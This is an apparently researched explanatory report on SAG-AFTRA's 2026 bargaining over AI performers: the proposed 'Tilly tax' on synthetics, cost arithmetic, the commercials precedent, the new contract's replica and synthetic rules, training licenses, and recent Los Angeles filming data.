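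Some accounts extend the fee to digital replicas, including EMARKETER's *SAG-AFTRA’s proposed ‘Tilly tax’ may erase AI talent’s cost advantage*, which credits Bloomberg. But the Bloomberg story, Swezey's *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (2026), lists both replicas and synthetics among the AI performers the union wanted to limit, then describes the fee as a charge on "synthetic" performers. After the deal, The Week's *Actors union and studios seal deal amid growing AI concerns* (2026) also described the union's main demand as equal pay for any "AI recreation or synthetic performance".

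Crabtree-Ireland's words support the narrower version. At CES he talked about what would happen if "synthetics" cost the same as a human, and the union does not use that word for replicas. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) says a synthetic must be "wholly synthetic and not based on an actual performer". If a producer designs a character to resemble a real actor, the replica rules apply. A fee on replicas would have added little, because the 2023 contract already generally required producers to pay an actor for the days of work that a replica did. Synthetics still had no such price, and the union wanted both kinds of AI performer to cost as much as a human.

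It is less certain that the union formally proposed the fee. Its national board unanimously approved a package of proposals the weekend before the talks, according to Particle.news' *SAG-AFTRA Opens Contract Talks With Studios as 2026 Bargaining Cycle Begins* (2026), and both sides then kept quiet under a media blackout. A month into bargaining, Davies still wrote that the union was "expected to propose" it. The headline on Swezey's story describes the union as already bargaining for the fee, but Crabtree-Ireland's only relevant remark in the story is about economic incentives in general. In May, after the deal was done, TheWrap again wrote only that people had expected the union to propose the fee.

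Two studio sources told TheWrap that the fee was a nonstarter, which is the best evidence that it came up in the talks. It is not conclusive, because the studios could have read about the idea in the press since January. In the union's magazine, Sean Astin recalled "a very long list of proposals" and said the studios had to give sound reasons for refusing any of them (SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026)). The fee may have been on that list. Crabtree-Ireland argued for it in public, and the studios would not accept it.

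### The economic argument

The union could not realistically get synthetic performers banned, so it tried to make them unattractive to producers. In March, Crabtree-Ireland spoke of the need to ensure that "the economic incentives drive work for humans", as Swezey reported. At CES he had predicted that if a synthetic performer cost the same as an actor, producers were "going to choose a human every time".

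Cost is part of the appeal of AI performers. In October 2025 Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, argued that AI extras could save millions of dollars, according to Duke University. He was promoting the film *Marty Supreme*, his acting debut.

The 2023 contract also gave producers a reason to prefer synthetics to replicas, because they had to consult and pay an actor only when they used a replica. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap in May that there was "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If he is right, a producer who could use either would often choose the synthetic to avoid consulting and paying an actor. A fee on synthetics would have removed the financial part of that incentive.

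The arithmetic is simple. Let *D* be scale, the contract's minimum pay, for one day's work, and let *b* be the benefit contributions that the employer owes, as a share of pay. An actor hired at scale for three days costs the producer

*H* = 3*D*(1 + *b*).

Let *C* be the cost of making a synthetic for the same role, including the artists, the computing and the failed attempts. With no fee, the producer saves *H* − *C* by choosing the synthetic, provided *C* is smaller than *H*. If the producer must also pay a fee equal to *H*, the synthetic costs *C* + *H*. It is then more expensive than the actor by

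(*C* + *H*) − *H* = *C*.

This holds for any daily rate and any length of role. The difference shrinks as *C* falls, but a synthetic performer can never cost less than the actor, however cheap AI video becomes.

Such a fee would also have protected the union's other gains. Every raise actors win increases *H*, which makes replacing them more tempting. The 2026 deal, for example, adds 1% to the studios' pension contribution rate, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. If that means one percentage point of pay, the saving from using a synthetic in this three-day role rises by 0.03*D*. A fee equal to *H* would rise by the same amount, so the synthetic would still cost *C* more than the actor.

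The table uses round numbers for easy arithmetic: scale of $1,000 a day, contributions of 20% and a synthetic that costs $500 to make. The last two rows assume an actor who would have earned $50,000 for the same three days, with contributions due on the whole amount.

| Role and fee | Human actor | Synthetic, including fee | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale role, no fee | $3,600 | $500 | Synthetic, by $3,100 |
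| Scale role, fee covers pay and contributions | $3,600 | $4,100 | Human, by $500 |
| Scale role, fee covers pay only | $3,600 | $3,500 | Synthetic, by $100 |
| $50,000 role, fee set at scale | $60,000 | $4,100 | Synthetic, by $55,900 |
| $50,000 role, fee matches the actor's pay and contributions | $60,000 | $60,500 | Human, by $500 |

The fee's effect would therefore have depended heavily on its wording. If it covered pay but left out benefit contributions, a studio could still save money by using a cheap enough synthetic performer. If it were fixed at scale, it would protect actors who work for scale but do little for anyone who earns much more.

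Stars already have some protection, because studios pay them partly for their fame and a newly invented performer has none. A fee fixed at scale would leave experienced supporting actors less protected, because producers pay them well above scale for their skill but their names sell few tickets. The version TheWrap described, based on what the production *would have paid*, would in principle protect them too. But someone would have to decide what an actor who was never hired would have earned, and the producer would have a strong incentive to say scale. Residuals would also be hard to estimate, since they may continue for years after the shoot.

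Crabtree-Ireland's "every time" also assumes that an actor costs only pay and contributions, but a production may also pay for travel, costume, makeup and the crew's time. If these come to *K*, a human costs *H* + *K* and a synthetic with the fee costs *C* + *H*, so the human is cheaper only when *K* is less than *C*. *K* may be small when the synthetic replaces one minor character in a scene that a crew is filming anyway. But when AI generates the whole scene, *K* includes much of the cost of a day's shooting, and the producer could pay the full fee and still save money.

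*C* may not be tiny, however. EMARKETER cautioned that the evidence on whether AI reduces costs or raises productivity is mixed. A generated character has to look the same from shot to shot and respond to a director, which takes paid work.

Some producers might prefer a synthetic performer even if it cost more than an actor. A studio could own a character like Tilly outright, use it in sequels without negotiating, and never have to schedule around its other jobs. A fee equal to an actor's cost would not remove those advantages. If the fee failed to deter producers from using synthetic performers, it would not help actors much, because its revenue would grow only as they lost roles. Brendan Bradley, a member of the union's AI task force, conceded that the fee was not a perfect solution and called it "the best bad idea we've got in 2026", according to theGeek.games' *The “Tilly Tax” Is SAG-AFTRA’s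 Next Move Against AI Actors*.

### The precedent in commercials

The union had already won a similar fee from advertisers. Its new commercials contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies, runs until 31 March 2028. The memorandum of the contract is dated 8 May 2025 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). An actor in a commercial earns a session fee for making it and use fees when it runs. The advertiser also pays holding fees to keep the commercial available between runs.

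Under the contract, an advertiser that uses a replica for work the actor would otherwise have done in person owes 1.5 session fees at scale for each commercial. It also owes the same use and holding fees as if the actor had worked in person. It can count one session fee toward the use fees, but the remaining half fee is always an extra cost. It owes no additional session pay if the actor's existing fee already covered the work, which mostly applies to well-paid performers. In SAG-AFTRA's announcement (2025), Crabtree-Ireland said that the deal "puts rules and a price tag on digital replica use".

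The contract defines a synthetic much as the 2023 film contract does, and both exclude characters voiced by a human. An advertiser could therefore avoid the charge by hiring a voice actor, but that would still employ at least one performer.

The contract bars advertisers from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy" in hiring performers. An advertiser that does so must pay the benefit plans what a human would have earned in the role, including session, holding and use fees. The word "materially" lets the union object even when saving money was not the main reason. But the union must still show that money mattered, and an advertiser can nearly always also offer a creative reason.

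The advertiser owes these payments whatever its motive. If the commercial has at least one human in an on-camera principal role, the advertiser must pay 1.5 session fees for the synthetic performer, plus benefit contributions, within 30 days of first airing. It must also pay scale use and holding fees where a human in that kind of role would have received them. According to the union's summary for members, also from SAG-AFTRA (2025), this money goes to the benefit funds.

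The full contribution rate is 23.5%, but advertisers that authorize the committee to bargain for them pay 19.95%. At the full rate, a human's session costs an advertiser 1.235 session fees and a synthetic's costs 1.8525, excluding the cost of generating the footage. For a performer paid scale, this part of the charge therefore makes the synthetic more expensive than the human, whereas the fee the union was considering for film would only have matched the human cost. Like the film fee fixed at scale in the table, it would not stop an advertiser from saving money by replacing a highly paid performer.

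The rule for a commercial with no human performers is much weaker. The advertiser and the union must negotiate in good faith over the amount of the contribution, "if any". The union's summary omits "if any", so members could easily assume that some payment is guaranteed. DLA Piper's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025), written by the advertisers' own negotiators, includes the phrase.

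An advertiser may pay least by hiring no human actors. Suppose it wants a commercial about a family of four at breakfast. If it hires one parent and generates the other three people, it owes the set payments for all three. If it generates all four, the payments become negotiable and could total zero, although the ban on using synthetics to save money still applies.

An advertiser that creates a synthetic by prompting an AI system with a performer's name, photograph or recording needs that performer's consent and must pay at least one session fee, but owes nothing further under the synthetics rules. One session fee is less than 1.5 session fees plus use and holding fees, so a producer might also save money by finding an actor willing to lend a photograph for the minimum. Actors can demand more, but those who need the money most may not feel able to.

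SAG-AFTRA told members that these provisions "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers". This is fair for a scale role in a commercial that includes a human principal, if the advertiser does not use the prompting rule, but too optimistic for commercials with no humans in them. According to TheWrap, the union had also made record labels pay the same streaming royalties on a synthetic voice track as on a human one, so by 2026 it could point to two industries that had accepted the principle of equal cost.

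Film studios could reasonably answer that commercials are easier to price. Each commercial has a set session fee for each kind of performer and may last only 15 or 30 seconds, about as much as video models could generate at once in early 2026. A film role can take anything from a day to several months. Advertisers also had not agreed to an automatic fee in every case, since they kept the words "if any" for commercials made entirely with synthetics.

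### Why the studios refused

The two studio sources who called the fee a nonstarter told TheWrap that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios. TheWrap linked this to the studios' reluctance in 2023 to write rules for untried technology.

There are practical reasons for this position. To charge the fee, the two sides would have to agree on how many days a human would have worked on a generated performance. They would also have to decide whether a generated face in the back of a crowd counts as a role, and what to charge for a scene that the producer would have cut rather than film with actors. In early 2026 there was almost no experience to help answer these questions, and if the negotiators guessed badly, both sides would be bound by the mistake until the contract expired.

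The technology's limits gave the studios' case some support. Before the talks, some AI experts told TheWrap that the excitement about Tilly was overblown and that nobody could yet make a synthetic performer good enough for a Hollywood film. Even Seedance 2.0 was limited to 15-second clips.

But if the studios had no plans to use synthetics, the fee would have cost them nothing. Their refusal suggests that they wanted to keep the option of using synthetics later without having already agreed to a fee. Employers ordinarily want that kind of flexibility, and it is also why the union wanted to set the fee early. Once studios have built budgets and production methods around synthetics, a fee becomes an immediate expense, and they have more reason to fight it.

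The studios also undermined their argument for waiting by asking for a longer contract. They went into the talks seeking five years instead of the usual three, TheWrap reported, and got four. A three-year contract lets the union return fairly soon with evidence. Each added year keeps both sides under rules they wrote before they had any experience, in a field where ByteDance doubled the length of its clips in under six months. Insiders on both sides had acknowledged before the talks that a longer contract would probably need to provide for more frequent discussions about AI.

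Studios could also object that the fee would pay for work nobody did. This is a serious argument, though the sources TheWrap quoted did not make it. Wages pay for labor, and replica payments compensate a person whose face or voice the producer has used, but with a synthetic performer there is no such person. Studios did not keep paying painters' wages into a fund when digital effects replaced painted backgrounds, and they could ask why actors should be treated differently.

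The union's 2025 statement on Tilly suggests the reply that actors did do some of the work, because developers trained the program on their performances. This is a good argument for paying performers for training, but a weaker one for this fee. The fee would be the same for a synthetic performer even if its model was trained only on licensed material, and there would be no fee for a generated monster even if its model was trained on thousands of actors. The studios were also unlikely to accept the premise. Studio insiders told TheWrap to expect significant resistance to paying for training, on the grounds that it brings in no direct revenue.

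A better reply is that each role given to a synthetic reduces funding for the health and pension plans that actors still depend on, because employers fund those plans through contributions on what actors earn. A fee can replace those contributions without anyone pretending that a synthetic has worked. However, this justifies only the contribution part of the fee, which is $600 of the $3,600 in the table's example. The union has to defend the remaining $3,000 as a deterrent, meant to make studios hire people. It can legitimately bargain for that money, but the studios do not already owe it.

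Studios also had to consider competitors and later negotiations. The fee would bind only signatories, so a producer outside the contract could use synthetics without paying it. TheWrap noted that SAG-AFTRA's contracts often influence one another and that the writers' and directors' unions would be watching what the actors got. A fee for replacing an actor with AI could easily have led to a demand for a similar fee for replacing a writer. In July 2026, the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) reported that industry participants had discussed how the new film terms on synthetics might shape future commercials contracts.

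Instead of the fee, the two sides agreed on a standard that a synthetic performer must meet before it can take a human role, with bargaining and arbitration when they disagree. Ivy Kagen Bierman, who chairs Loeb & Loeb's entertainment practice, told TheWrap that this "opens the door to continued discussion in real time on real projects" and could lead to more concrete rules in the next contract. Her comment supports the studios' preference for learning from actual cases, but that approach is difficult for the union because each case will begin with a producer who wants to give an actor's role to a synthetic performer.

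## What the 2026 contract says about AI

### The negotiations and the vote

SAG-AFTRA and the studios bargained from 9 February to 15 March and again from 27 April to 2 May, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). TheWrap reported that they paused for six weeks so the studios could begin talks with the Writers Guild, the screenwriters' union. During the break, SAG-AFTRA told members in its magazine to ignore any bargaining news that did not come from the union. The studios were due to start talks with the directors on 11 May, and the actors could use June if they needed more time.

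The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The studios wanted a fourth year for stability, and SAG-AFTRA told members it had agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile. Minimum pay rises by 3% each July, or about 12.6% over the term. Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, described the negotiations as free of drama and said a strike was never likely.

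The union's national board approved the deal in a vote that Sean Astin called "decisive", according to Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA National Board "Decisively" Approves Tentative Agreement* (2026). Members then voted from 14 May to 4 June. They ratified the contract by 91.42% to 8.58%, on a turnout of 19.25%, according to Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. In 2023, 78.33% had voted in favor, on a turnout of 38.15%. As a share of eligible members, support therefore fell from about 30% to 18%, and opposition from about 8% to under 2%. The 2023 vote settled a long strike in which AI was a main dispute, so more members had a reason to take part. Those who had opposed the earlier deal may have changed their minds by 2026, or they may not have voted.

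The union summarized the new terms for members in 18 pages. On 11 May the Association of Talent Agents, the trade group for actors' agents, circulated the parts its members needed in *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which often gives the old rule beside the new one. A summary is a less reliable guide than the contract language because exact wording can matter. In the 2023 contract, one "and" determined which AI prompts needed an actor's consent.

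### Digital replicas

The two sides had scanning in mind when they wrote the 2023 rules. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) defined an employment-based digital replica as one that required "the performer's physical participation". But a producer can now build a replica from footage the crew has already shot for the film. On a strict reading, that replica was neither employment-based, because the actor took no part in making it, nor independently created, because the actor had a job on the film. A separate 2023 rule required consent for altering a recorded performance but set no pay.

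Under the new contract, a replica that a producer makes without a scan counts as employment-based, for both principal actors and extras, and the usual consent and pay rules apply. The agents' excerpt presents this as a clarification. The union already read the old rule broadly. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) told members that they "might be asked to participate" in making a replica, which implies that a producer could also make one without them.

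The next change concerns the word "scripted". Since 2023 a producer has not needed an actor's consent for a digital change that leaves the scene substantially "as scripted, performed and/or recorded", but the contract did not specify which script. Suppose an actor plays a doctor who comforts a patient, and after the shoot the producer rewrites the scene so that the doctor threatens the patient. The producer could have altered the actor's face and voice to match the new script and claimed that the scene was still "as scripted". Under the 2026 contract, only a script that the actor received by the last day they performed the scene counts. The wording also implies that the actor performed the scene, so a producer would struggle to apply the exception to one the actor never shot.

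Producers still have other exceptions. Under the 2023 contract, they could adjust timing, pitch, clarity, costume and cosmetic details, or make "an adjustment in dialogue or narration", without asking. The agents' excerpt includes no change to that list. A producer who wanted to give the doctor a few new words might call them an adjustment in dialogue, and the two sides could disagree about how many words that covers.

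The 2026 contract sets a minimum fee for independently created replicas. Producers already needed written consent and had to pay benefit contributions on any fee, but the fee itself previously had no minimum. It must now be at least the day performer rate, which is scale for one day's work. The actor also earns residuals if a person would have earned them for the same performance. This category includes replicas of dead actors who had no job on the film. Their legal representatives give consent, or the union does if nobody can find a representative.

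The minimum gives some help to a lesser-known actor who has licensed a replica and has little bargaining power, but none to a star, who would ask for far more anyway. How much it helps is unclear, because the agents' excerpt sets "the day performer rate as the minimum payment" for an independently created replica without saying how to count the days. If the replica plays a part that would have taken an actor 20 days, the producer might owe just one day's pay. A producer that had hired the actor would generally owe 20 days' pay for using a replica in the same part.

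The 2026 contract will require producers to get an actor's consent before using a replica to dub their performance into a foreign language. Since 2023, producers have been free to change an actor's voice, lips and body movements for this purpose without asking. The new rule applies only to films and shows that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027, a year into the contract. Productions that start shooting before then can still be dubbed without consent at any time. The excerpt mentions no separate payment for dubbing, and the rule gives no say to the foreign voice actors who would otherwise have recorded the lines.

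The 2023 AI terms did not address strikes. A studio that already had a replica and the actor's consent could in principle have kept generating that actor's scenes while the actor was on strike. The new contract forbids this when the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Changes that need no consent remain lawful, so a studio could still finish the effects on scenes shot before a strike. The ban would matter most in the summer of 2030, when this contract expires, because the 2023 strike began after the old contract had expired. It would protect actors much less if studios could argue that the ban expired with the contract.

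Several other protections are new, with no equivalent in the 2023 AI terms:

- Producers may not use a replica of a minor to show them nude or in simulated sexual activity.
- They may not use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for anything unrelated to the production, apart from security equipment such as a fingerprint lock on a set door.
- They must restrict access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need, and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent theft and copying.
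- A producer that transfers ownership of a replica stays responsible for how the new owner uses it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner agrees in writing to follow the rules and accept arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot unreasonably refuse.

The transfer rule is the most valuable of these for a working actor. Studios merge, sell their libraries and go bankrupt, and without the rule an actor's replica could end up with a company that never signed the union's contract. The security rule is weaker, because a studio can defend itself after a leak by showing that its precautions were commercially reasonable. A duty to protect replicas is still worth having, because no contract can stop strangers from using one once it has leaked.

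The last and weakest change requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" before they ask an actor to be scanned. Previously, they had to give notice and get consent but did not need a reason. The new requirement is easy to meet, because the reason only has to be one that someone can put into words, and producers do not automatically have to tell the actor what it is. The rule may discourage a studio from scanning everyone on a set in case the data later proves useful. But it applies only to scans, and the contract's rule on replicas made from film footage reflects the fact that producers increasingly do not need scans.

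### What counts as a synthetic

The new contract shortens "synthetic performer" to "synthetic", presumably to avoid calling software a performer. A character must meet every part of the definition to count as a synthetic.

A character counts as a synthetic only if the producer made it with generative AI. The 2023 memorandum defined generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them, and it excluded established tools such as computer graphics and visual effects. A man sculpted by hand in graphics software isn't a synthetic, however lifelike he looks. This distinction is harder to draw now than it was in 2023, because effects artists can build a figure by hand and have AI generate its skin and hair. The union and a studio could reasonably disagree about whether that figure is a synthetic.

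A character is also a synthetic only if the producer has hired nobody for the role. If a studio employs a man to play a prison guard and then uses AI to give him another face, the guard is not a synthetic. Aron Peterson believed someone had hired two stuntmen for the Cruise–Pitt clip. If a studio did the same and gave them invented faces, the characters would probably not be synthetics either, because people had played the parts.

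The character has to look like a real actor, and the producer has to intend this. That excludes dragons, robots and cartoons, and perhaps a human figure so crude that it fools nobody. The rule is less clear for a synthetic that becomes famous. Millions of people know that Tilly Norwood is artificial, so a studio might argue that Tilly no longer gives the impression of being human. The union could reasonably reply that the test concerns how a character looks on screen, not what viewers have read about it, because otherwise a studio could exempt any character by publicizing that it is artificial.

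If viewers can recognize a real person, the character is a replica rather than a synthetic. SAG-AFTRA (2023) told members about their right to consent to characters that borrow only one feature, such as an actress's eyes, but said less about the rest of the 2023 clause. Under that clause, once the producer had the actor's consent and had bargained with them, it did not have to discuss the character further with the union or make any other payment under the section on synthetics.

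That could become a loophole under the new contract. Suppose a studio wants a synthetic in a leading role and pays an unknown actor a small sum for the use of their nose. If the old clause survives unchanged, the studio could argue that it only had to deal with that actor and need not justify the synthetic to the union. The union could reply that the new commitments on synthetics apply in addition to the old clause. The agents' excerpt does not mention the clause, so which side is right depends on how the new rules interact with it.

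Finally, a character counts as a synthetic only if no human voices it. This condition leaves the largest gap in the definition. A studio could generate the face and body of a detective who appears in every scene of a film and hire an actor to record the lines. The detective would not be a synthetic, so the studio would not have to notify the union or show that the character improved the film. The actor would perhaps work a few days in a recording booth instead of several weeks on set. A generated waiter who never speaks would still meet this condition, so the rules for replacing a silent waiter are stricter than those for replacing the on-screen work of a speaking lead.

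### When a producer may use one

The 2023 contract required producers to notify the union and bargain over the use of a synthetic performer, but it did not require them to have a good reason for using one. The 2026 contract keeps those duties and adds several commitments.

Producers accept a "principle strongly favoring human performances" and agree that human performers will continue to do the work the contract covers. TheWrap reported stronger wording, that studios will "overwhelmingly" use union performers. Neither version sets a number, so a studio that cast 95 humans and five synthetic performers could claim to follow both. The union would therefore find it hard to win a case about a single role on the principle alone.

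In the more useful commitment, producers agree that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer has to demonstrate that value. "Do not intend" is cautious language, since a company can change its intentions. However, the union can go to arbitration over a breach of any of these commitments, which suggests that the two sides meant this as more than a statement of current plans.

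Insiders told TheWrap that the two sides did not define the phrase. They did agree that the producer must show that the synthetic adds significant value over both a human actor and a digital replica of one. The comparison with a replica removes what would otherwise be the producer's easiest argument, that no human could safely do the scene. If a scene has a man fall burning from a tower, for example, a synthetic would clearly add something to live performance. But a replica of an actor can do the fall just as well, so on the union's reading the producer should use the replica. The actor might earn nothing extra for the fall, however. The 2023 contract exempted feats too dangerous for a human from its rules on consent and pay for using a hired actor's replica, and the agents' excerpt contains no change to that exemption.

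Some uses might pass the test. Crabtree-Ireland gave TheWrap the example of a character who is synthetic in the story. In a film about an AI actress, a studio could plausibly argue that a generated performance has a strangeness that a human's or a replica's would lack. Wanting a face nobody has ever seen would be a poor argument, because thousands of unknown actors could supply one.

Whether cost savings count as value is disputed. The value must be "to the motion picture", which favors the union, since saving money on an actor makes the studio richer but does not by itself make the film better. A studio could respond that it would spend the savings on the rest of the film. In the commercials contract, the union had won an explicit ban on using synthetics mainly or materially to save money on performers, but the agents' excerpt contains no such ban for film. Participants in Loeb & Loeb's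 *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026) wondered how well the film standard would suit advertising, where artistry is not always the main aim. They evidently took "value" to mean something artistic, and an arbitrator may well do the same.

The 2023 contract set no timetable for notice and bargaining, so a producer could tell the union late and then bargain briefly. Producers have now committed to a "strict" schedule. The excerpt gives no deadlines, but Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that he expected the process, including any arbitration, to take roughly a month. During that time, the union can ask for money, including the same payment for one role that the studios refused to accept as a general fee, but a studio does not have to agree.

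If a producer breaks these commitments, an arbitrator can award damages that are not "necessarily" limited to what a human would have earned in the role. If damages were limited to those wages, the producer would pay roughly the same as one who had hired an actor. But there is no formula or minimum for the higher amount. The only remedy mentioned in the excerpt is money, with no indication that an arbitrator could order a studio to remove a synthetic from a film.

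### Performances licensed for AI training

The studios conceded less on training. In 2023 they agreed to meet regularly with the union about payment for training and, on request, at least twice a year to review their use of generative AI. Under the 2026 contract, a producer must notify the union in writing when it licenses performances for training, and meet to discuss the license if the union asks. The discussion can include "remuneration, if any", and the union may have to keep what it learns confidential.

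The duty applies only if the producer receives compensation for the license and the customer is a company with no corporate tie to the producer. The license must also cover performances that actors gave under the union's film and television contracts, and it must be for training a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public.

A studio therefore doesn't have to give notice if it trains its own model on its own films or hands them to a sister company. Nor does it have to if it hires an AI firm to build a private tool for its own productions, since the public cannot use the tool. These are the models a studio would be most likely to use in place of actors. The 2023 promise of regular meetings covered such training, but only for the length of the 2023 contract.

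The duty also does not apply to companies that train on films without permission, as the studios accuse ByteDance of doing, because no producer has granted a license. A deal like Disney's with OpenAI would trigger the duty only if the license allowed training on actors' performances and Disney received compensation for that. Even then, Disney would not have to share the money or ask the actors for permission.

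Notice still has some value because licensing deals are often private, and the union cannot ask for a share of money it does not know about. By 2030 it could have a record of what AI companies pay for performances, which it lacked in 2026. The confidentiality agreements may limit how openly the union can use that record, but its negotiators would know the prices.

### The Cruise–Pitt clip in a studio film

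Suppose a studio that has signed the contract wants to use Robinson's 15-second clip in a feature film, as a fight between two invented characters who are soldiers in a ruined city. Cruise and Pitt have no other part in the film.

The soldiers are independently created digital replicas, because each gives the clear impression of being an identifiable actor and plays a character, and the studio has hired neither man for the role. They aren't synthetics, because anyone can recognize the two actors, so the studio does not have to notify the union or prove that the clip brings significant additional value. Robinson typed only two lines and used ByteDance's model instead of the studio's own, but neither fact changes the classification.

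The studio needs written consent from each actor before it uses the clip. The consent must be clear and conspicuous and include a reasonably specific description of the use, so permission to "use my likeness in the film" would probably not be enough. If Pitt agrees and Cruise refuses, the studio cannot use the footage that shows Cruise, and little of the fight would remain.

If both agree, the studio owes each at least one day's pay at scale, plus benefit contributions, and residuals if a human performance would have earned them. Using the earlier table's round figures of $1,000 a day and 20% in contributions, the minimum for the pair is $2,400 before residuals. Under the 2023 contract, the minimum was whatever the two men would accept. Neither would sell a fight scene for $1,200, so their power to refuse protects them more than the new minimum does.

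Small changes to the plan produce very different results:

| What the studio does | How the contract classifies the fighters | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the clip with the two men as invented characters | Independently created replicas | From each actor, in writing | At least one day at scale each, contributions and any residuals due |
| Uses the clip with the two men as "Tom Cruise" and "Brad Pitt" | Outside the 2023 definitions of both replicas and synthetics | None under the AI terms | None under the AI terms |
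| Hires both actors and generates a new fight from the film's own footage | Employment-based replicas | From each actor, and can be part of the hiring contract | Nothing extra if their fees put them under Schedule F |
| Changes the faces until nobody can recognize them, with AI voices | Synthetics | No actor's, but notice to the union and proof of significant additional value | Open to bargaining |
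| Changes the faces and hires two actors for the voices | Neither | None for the faces | The voice actors' pay |

The second row describes the clip more or less as Robinson posted it. The 2023 definition of an independently created replica covers one "performing in the role of a character" and explicitly excludes actors appearing as themselves, so it would not cover a film in which Tom Cruise appears as Tom Cruise. The fighters could not be synthetics either, because they are recognizable. The agents' excerpt describes independently created replicas more loosely, as replicas the producer did not make, but it does not list a change to the definition. If the old wording stands, the two actors would have to rely on the law, mainly their right of publicity.

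The studio could also claim that, under the 2023 exception for satire and parody, it needs no consent even for the soldiers. That argument is serious if the film mocks aging action stars, but bad if the studio just wants a spectacular fight with famous faces. Calling the scene a parody afterward would not help much.

In the third row, the contract guarantees the actors less additional money for the replicas than it would if the studio had never hired them. This is less unfair than it looks, because Schedule F actors negotiate a large fee for the film and can refuse the replica or charge for it during that negotiation.

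If the studio released the film without asking, the union could take the case to arbitration, but the new provision for damages above an actor's wages covers synthetics, not replicas. Under the 2023 rule on replicas, the arbitrator could award only money, and the agents' excerpt mentions no change to that rule.

### The animation contracts

Voice actors in television animation work under separate contracts. On 17 September 2026, SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP reached a tentative agreement on two of them, for television animation and basic cable, according to *SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement on Animation Contracts* (First Comics News, 2026). Members ratified both on 29 October by 94.5% to 5.05%, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026). These figures do not add up to 100%, so one may be mistyped. The contracts have the same dates and 12.6%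 raise over four years as the live-action contract.

They also adopt its AI terms, at least in outline. Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, reported that the new agreement includes the improvements from the live-action deal and keeps the provisions written for animation performers. The union won its first AI protections specifically for voice actors in the previous animation contract, which members ratified in 2024. Neither Lang nor Ray lists the individual AI terms.

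Some of the live-action terms would transfer easily to animation. Pay for independently created replicas, the strike ban and the rules on security and transfer make as much sense for a copied voice as for a copied face. Consent for dubbing matters even more in animation, because the voice is the actor's whole performance and a studio could replace the foreign-language cast with one American actor speaking every language.

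The live-action definition of a synthetic fits animation badly because it describes a character that looks like a real actor, and most cartoon characters don't. If a studio gave a talking dog an AI-generated voice, it would take a voice actor's job without creating a synthetic under that definition. Voice actors have to depend on the provisions written specifically for animation in such cases.

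## Whether AI video is costing actors work

AI video could undercut performers' livelihoods, as SAG-AFTRA claimed in February, in three ways. A company could use an AI copy of a star to avoid paying the star's fee. A producer filming in the ordinary way could give minor parts to synthetic performers instead of hiring extras, stunt performers, voice actors or actors with a few lines. Or someone could generate a whole show without hiring a cast.

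Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt probably didn't lose any paid jobs to the clip that copied them. The screenwriter Rhett Reese was alarmed that an expensive-looking fight had apparently been made without a shoot. This suggests that AI video could replace whole productions, unless the clip began as stunt footage.

### Jobs and filming in Los Angeles

Film and television work in Los Angeles has shrunk sharply, but most of the decline came before Seedance 2.0 existed. The industry averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in the county in 2025, 36.3% below its 2022 peak, according to a county analysis that Hall (2026) summarized in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*. The peak was unusually high because streaming companies had doubled their American output, from 260 series in 2019 to 539 in 2022. By 2025 they were down to 414. Employment in 2025 was 21.3% below its 2019 level, so slightly more than half of the loss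 since the peak reversed growth that had occurred since 2019.

Work also moved out of the county. Production of cinema films there fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, and the county's analysts attributed more than three-quarters of that fall to lost market share, meaning that companies made the films elsewhere. By that estimate, all other causes, including AI, account for less than 13 percentage points of the fall.

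Relocation cannot explain the whole decline. The entertainment data company Luminate (2026) found that many production centers outside Los Angeles were also struggling, and Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, described an international fall in production spending. AI could cause a worldwide decline, but so could studios' lack of money. Mergers could also reduce actors' work. Hall reported that Paramount Skydance's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery put about 2,495 jobs in Greater Los Angeles at risk, mostly in areas such as administration and technology. Actors would lose work later, if the merged company made fewer films, and that loss would be hard to distinguish from one caused by AI.

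If AI had been replacing Hollywood shoots since February, filming in Los Angeles should have fallen faster in 2026 than in 2025. It fell more slowly. The permit office FilmLA counted 19,694 days of location shooting in 2025, down 16.1%, in FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*. The quarterly totals in SHOOT's *Encouraging Signs For L.A. Area Filming* (2026), MyNewsLA's *Film, Television Projects Falter but Tax Credits Bring in New Work* (2026) and MyNewsLA's *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) add up to 14,003 days for January to September 2026, about 7% fewer than a year earlier. The most recent quarter varied a great deal by type of production:

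| Type of production | Shoot days, July–September 2025 | Shoot days, July–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature films | 522 | 533 | +2.1% |
| Television drama | 545 | 494 | −9.4% |
| Television comedy | 79 | 192 | +143% |
| Reality television | 649 | 630 | −2.9% |
| Commercials | 668 | 562 | −15.9% |
| Online content | 478 | 556 | +16.3% |
| All filming, including types not listed | 4,380 | 4,171 | −4.8% |

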